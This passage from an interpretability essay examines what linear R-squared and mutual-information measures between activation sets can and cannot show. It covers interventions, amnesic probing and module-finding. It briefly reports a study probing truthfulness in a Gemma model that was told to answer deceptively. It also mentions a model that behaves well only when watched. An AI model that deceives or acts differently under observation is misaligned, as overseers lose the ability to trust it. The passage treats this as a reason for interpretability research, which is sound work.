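*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) has the closest comparison for a large language model. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token, before each attention and feed-forward layer. They then correlated the value of each of the 4,096 dimensions at one point with its value at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth, while the estimated mutual information fell sharply in the early layers.

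They call this an apparent paradox and suggest that simple linear relations replace complex nonlinear ones in later layers. Mutual information could fall this way because it includes nonlinear dependence, but the early layers would need a great deal of nonlinear dependence that later disappears. For Gaussian activations, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 would instead raise the mutual information from 0.51 to 1.16 nats.

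The estimator offers a simpler explanation. Fernando and Guitchounts estimated smooth probability densities for each pair of values and give their formula as

$$\sum p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} ,$$

where *p* is a density. To approximate mutual information, a sum over a grid has to multiply each term by the area of a grid cell, and the formula doesn't include this area. Suppose the grid always has the same number of points and stretches with the data. Multiplying both activations by 10 then divides every joint density by 100, and the sum falls by the same factor, although the true mutual information hasn't changed. The activations in Llama do grow with depth, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that the information falls as they grow. If their code follows the printed formula, this growth alone could produce the fall.

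Two checks would help settle the question. The first is to divide every activation by its standard deviation before estimating the information, which would remove the effect of scale. The second is to compare the estimates in the later layers with the corrected linear bound from the previous section, which the squared correlations give. If the estimates fall below that bound, there is no paradox to explain.

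## What a linear baseline cannot establish

A high R-squared shows that two sets of activations vary together on a particular set of inputs. It doesn't show that one part of the network sends information to the other, or that later layers use the information the linear map captures. Similarly, a low R-squared doesn't establish a boundary between modules.

### Predictability without communication

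Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a photograph on two separate tracks that share only the input image. Ducks cast many of the shadows in the training photographs, so activations in the two tracks are correlated even though no information passes between them. Researchers looking for a definition of modularity used this example to show why mutual information can mislead.

Suppose a network correctly counts the ducks and the shadows in each image, and computes the two counts separately. Every duck casts one shadow, the number of ducks has a variance of 4, and other objects add an independent number of shadows with a variance of 1. A linear map from the duck count to the shadow count then has an R-squared of 4/5, or 0.8, even though deleting the network's duck count would leave its shadow count unchanged. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) make the general point in *Quantifying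 causal influences* that a common cause can give two variables mutual information when neither influences the other.

This problem is most obvious within a layer. Units in the same layer of an ordinary feed-forward network are not connected to each other, so one half can predict the other only because both depend on earlier activations. The problem disappears when the source is the target's only input, as with the input and output of a feed-forward layer. Janzing and colleagues accept mutual information as a measure of causal strength in that case, because the dependence is due entirely to the source's influence.

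### Why subtracting the input's information doesn't help

An obvious repair is to subtract whatever the two parts both share with the input. If *A* is the input and *B* and *C* are two parts of the network, the information common to all three is

$$I(A;B;C) = I(B;C) - I(B;C\mid A) .$$

In a deterministic network, *A* determines both *B* and *C*, so $I(B;C\mid A)$ is zero and the common information equals $I(B;C)$. Subtracting the common information from $I(B;C)$ therefore always leaves zero, which is correct for the ducks and shadows but wrong for parts that communicate. Suppose the input is 345,789, *B* divides it by three to get 115,263, and *C* adds this result to the input to get 461,052. *C* depends on the number it receives from *B*, but the subtraction still gives zero.

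*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) stresses that conditioning on the input isn't the same as removing a fixed quantity of shared information. Conditioning can also increase dependence. For example, suppose *C* is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither bit alone provides any information about *C*, but once we know one of them, the other provides one bit of information about *C*.

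Restricting the predictor to linear maps, as in conditional probing, avoids the automatic zero that conditional mutual information gives when the input determines both activations, but it still doesn't detect communication. Suppose the input is a Gaussian number with mean zero, and two separate tracks each compute its square. A linear map from the input predicts neither track. Adding one track as a predictor raises the R-squared for the other from 0 to 1, although the tracks never exchange anything.

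### Setting the activations by intervention

The test proposed with the duck example would change *B* and measure how *C* responds. The first step is to run the network on the training data and record its activations. The second is to run it again on the same inputs, but with *B* set to values that it wouldn't normally take for those inputs. The suggestion is to draw these values from *B*'s usual distribution, so that its values are typical overall but no longer depend on the input.

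Their measure has the form of mutual information, with probabilities under intervention in place of ordinary conditional ones. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes an earlier measure of this kind by Ay and Polani, called information flow:

$$I(B\to C)=\sum_b P(b)\sum_c P(c\mid do(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid do(b'))} .$$

Here $do(b)$ means setting *B* to the value *b*, rather than observing that it has this value. Without the interventions, the formula is ordinary mutual information. For the ducks and shadows, the formula with interventions gives zero, because the distribution of *C* is the same whatever value we give *B*.

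If the input in the division-by-three example is instead Gaussian with a variance of 9, *B* has a variance of 1. In normal operation *C* is exactly four times *B*, and R-squared is 1. When we draw *B* independently of the input, *C* has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. *B* contributes only a tenth of that, so the R-squared under intervention is 0.1, and the information flow is 0.08 bits. Most of the original score came from the input, which reached *C* both directly and through *B*.

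The researchers say that their measure comes from intuition and that they have no proof it is right. It gave sensible answers in a thought experiment with coin tosses, but they hadn't tested it on anything more complicated. They are least sure which values to give *B*, and they don't know how to apply the measure when both parts span several layers and can send information to each other. They also planned to sort continuous activations into about ten bins and count frequencies, which would bring back the problems of binned estimates.

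Janzing and colleagues object to information flow itself. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent fair bits, and *C* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Setting *B* to 0 or 1 leaves *C* equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the information flow from *B* to *C* is zero, even though flipping *B* always flips *C*. Holding *A* fixed makes the measure positive in this example, but if *B* normally copies *A* instead of being independent of it, fixing *A* also fixes *B* and the measure is zero again.

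They propose cutting the connection from *B* to *C* and feeding *C* an independent value from *B*'s usual distribution. Causal strength is then the divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. It is 1 bit in this example, whether *B* is independent of *A* or copies it. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, however, the divergence is usually infinite, for the same reason that mutual information is.

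A simpler test keeps the input fixed but replaces the value of *B* that *C* receives with the value from another randomly chosen input. The score is half the mean squared change in *C*, divided by the normal variance of *C*. It is 0 for the ducks and shadows, 1 for the two bits and 1/16 for division by three, where *B* contributes a quarter of *C*. Like all of these interventions, the test can create combinations of activations that the network never normally produces, so the change in *C* may not reflect normal operation.

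### Information that the network doesn't use

Even if a source influences its target, the network's output may not depend on the information the linear map recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units, which compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit and *k* perfectly from the third, but changing either unit has no effect on the output.

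A linear map is no better at identifying which units matter. It predicts the output from the first and third units with an R-squared of 1 by adding them. The same thing can happen in large networks, because a residual stream keeps whatever the layers don't remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that a probe can find but later computation never accesses.

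The weights of the fitted map don't show which source dimensions later layers use. If two source dimensions are nearly identical and later layers use only one of them, ridge regression still divides the weight about equally between them.

To test for use, a researcher has to remove the information and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the method as four checks:

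1. Does the model contain the property?
2. Does it predict words less well after the researcher removes the property?
3. Is the drop larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does explicitly supplying the property again bring performance close to its original level?

The original study removed each property by projecting out the directions that a linear probe used to predict it. Across properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the effect of removal (p = 0.87). The study covered only a handful of properties, so a moderate correlation is still possible, but probe accuracy clearly could not substitute for running the intervention. The 2025 paper recommends two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, because they should remove the target information more precisely. Precision matters because a good intervention changes one intended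 factor and leaves the rest as intact as possible, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains.

The test also works for a map between layers. After fitting the map, the researcher finds the few source directions that contribute most to its predictions. On new inputs, they replace the activations' coordinates along those directions with those from another input, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in the output. They should compare this change with the effect of replacing random directions that carry the same variance, because an equal number of random directions may carry very little. A much larger change for the chosen directions is evidence that the network uses them, but a small difference is harder to interpret because the network may get the same information from elsewhere, such as another token position.

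In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer 20 activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

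Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped the answer for 6%, and removing random features flipped it for 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones, so the probe depended heavily on features with little effect on the answer.

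The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The random features are also a weak control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The results support testing directly whether a model uses the information a probe detects. But they cover one probe in one model, so they don't support a general estimate of how much of that information goes unused.

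R-squared can also miss activations that the network does need, as Whipp's high-scoring but damaging replacement in llama-160m showed.

### Does low predictability mark a module?

A commenter on *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposed training a model to predict the activations of one set of neurons from those of another. The commenter expected the prediction losses to give straightforward estimates of quantities such as mutual information.

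One person replied that it wasn't clear what to do with the results. Suppose one half of layer 7 explains 40% of the variance in the other half, and larger predictors gradually raise this towards perhaps 55%. They asked what would follow from the halves being that predictable, rather than more or less so, and what anyone would do with the trained predictor. They were mainly interested in such techniques as part of a focused project to understand what models are thinking, and didn't know what to make of them in isolation.

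The commenter answered that if two halves of a network share little information, a researcher can understand one before the other. Clustering neurons by such measurements could therefore divide a network into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, for researchers to interpret one at a time. Because the measurement is differentiable, researchers could also use it to train a network to become more modular.

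A single R-squared value, such as 40%, has no fixed meaning because R-squared depends heavily on how redundant the layer is. Suppose a layer has 768 units but its activations vary in only 50 directions. Almost any 384 units then determine all 50 coordinates and predict the other 384 perfectly, whatever the units do.

But the clustering proposal compares different divisions of a layer, and these comparisons can be informative. If random halves of a layer predict each other with an R-squared of about 0.9, and one division gives 0.1, that division reflects some structure in the activations. A researcher would have good reason to study those two groups of neurons separately first.

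Even then, the groups might not be modules, if a module is a group of units that function together. Suppose one group holds a number *a*, another holds an independent number *b*, and the next layer multiplies them. Neither group predicts the other, but nobody could explain the computation by studying one group alone. Clustering by predictability would separate these units even though they work together, and it would probably merge the duck and shadow tracks, which work separately.

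The linear test is almost useless for finding modules among directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. The work behind the duck example considers this change because single neurons may not be the natural units of a network's computation. The coordinates of any layer's activations along its principal directions are uncorrelated by construction. If we split those directions into two equal groups, R-squared between the groups is zero on the data used to find the directions, even in an untrained network. A nonlinear predictor might find dependence between the groups, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that they function separately either.

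A network trained to lower a linear R-squared could do so by replacing a shared number with a nonlinear function of that number, without separating the computations.

Linear maps are probably most useful here for narrowing the search for modules. In the work behind the duck example, the plan was to compare the information exchanged between two groups across many possible divisions of a network, and to take the division with the least exchange as the modules. A full search was expected to take far too much computation for a real network, so the suggestion was to use a faster measure for most of it and check the candidates with interventions. R-squared could be that measure, but it would miss some candidates, since a shared input can make separate modules look connected.

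Christiano's post sets the higher standard of understanding a part well enough to replace it without harming performance. His example is a group of neurons in an image classifier that seem to detect curves. Setting their activations to zero lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written curve detector recovered half of the lost accuracy. Christiano warns that the sample was small and that recovering all of the lost accuracy would be much more convincing. A fitted linear map can also pass a replacement test without explaining what the part does.

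### Will the result hold for other inputs?

The duck and shadow example also shows how a map that fits well can fail on new data, even when the network hasn't changed. Suppose the new photographs were taken under an overcast sky, where ducks cast no visible shadows. The number of ducks still has a variance of 4 and the number of other shadows a variance of 1, but the two are unrelated. The old map still adds a shadow for every duck. Even if we correct its average prediction, its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, so its R-squared is 1 - 5/1 = -4. Refitting the map on the new photographs gives an R-squared of zero.

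R-squared can fall even when the relation between source and target stays the same. If the target is the source plus independent noise with a variance of 1, R-squared is 0.9 when the source has a variance of 9, but only 0.5 when it has a variance of 1. The best linear map and its mean squared error are the same in both cases. Reporting the mean squared error beside R-squared makes this case easy to recognise.

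A nonlinear relation can look linear on a narrow range of inputs. If the target is the square of the source, a linear map has an R-squared above 0.999 for source values spread evenly between 10 and 11, and zero for values spread evenly between -1 and 1. The R-squared would stay high with more rows from the first range, so it would not reveal the curve.

To test for these effects, a researcher can score the original map on a different kind of input and then fit a new map there. If the original map still scores well, the result extends at least to the new inputs. If only the new map scores well, the relation is roughly linear on both kinds of input but has different weights. If both score badly, the source may no longer predict the target linearly, or the target's variance may have shrunk, and the squared error helps to distinguish the two. The new inputs should include whatever the conclusion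 is meant to cover, such as computer code, other languages or very long texts. Whipp found similar patterns on three collections of text, but all were in English, and source code is among the tests still to do.

An average over a broad data set can hide failures on particular kinds of input, so those need to be tested separately. If a map predicts 99% of rows perfectly and explains nothing on the other 1%, and both groups have the same mean and variance, the pooled score is 0.99. This matters because Christiano wants interpretability partly to detect a model that behaves well in training only because people are watching. Such a model might behave differently on inputs too rare to affect the score much.

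Mutual information also depends on the inputs, unlike channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any distribution of source values could produce. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as a measure of potential influence and mutual information as a measure of actual influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because capacity can depend on source values that rarely or never appear in the data, where estimates are poor. For activations, the choice of test inputs therefore affects the result, whether a researcher reports R-squared or mutual information in bits.

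### What a good linear fit supports

Whipp's measurements support the claim that the feed-forward layer in block 1 of GPT-2 acts like a linear map for about 95% of the pooled variance of its outputs on held-out Wikipedia text.

When the target depends on more than the source, or doesn't depend on the source at all, the linear fit shows only that a later component could obtain the predicted part of the target from the source in one linear step. An intervention is needed to show whether any component does so.

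The corrected linear bound on mutual information doesn't depend on why the source and target are related, so it holds for the duck and shadow tracks too.
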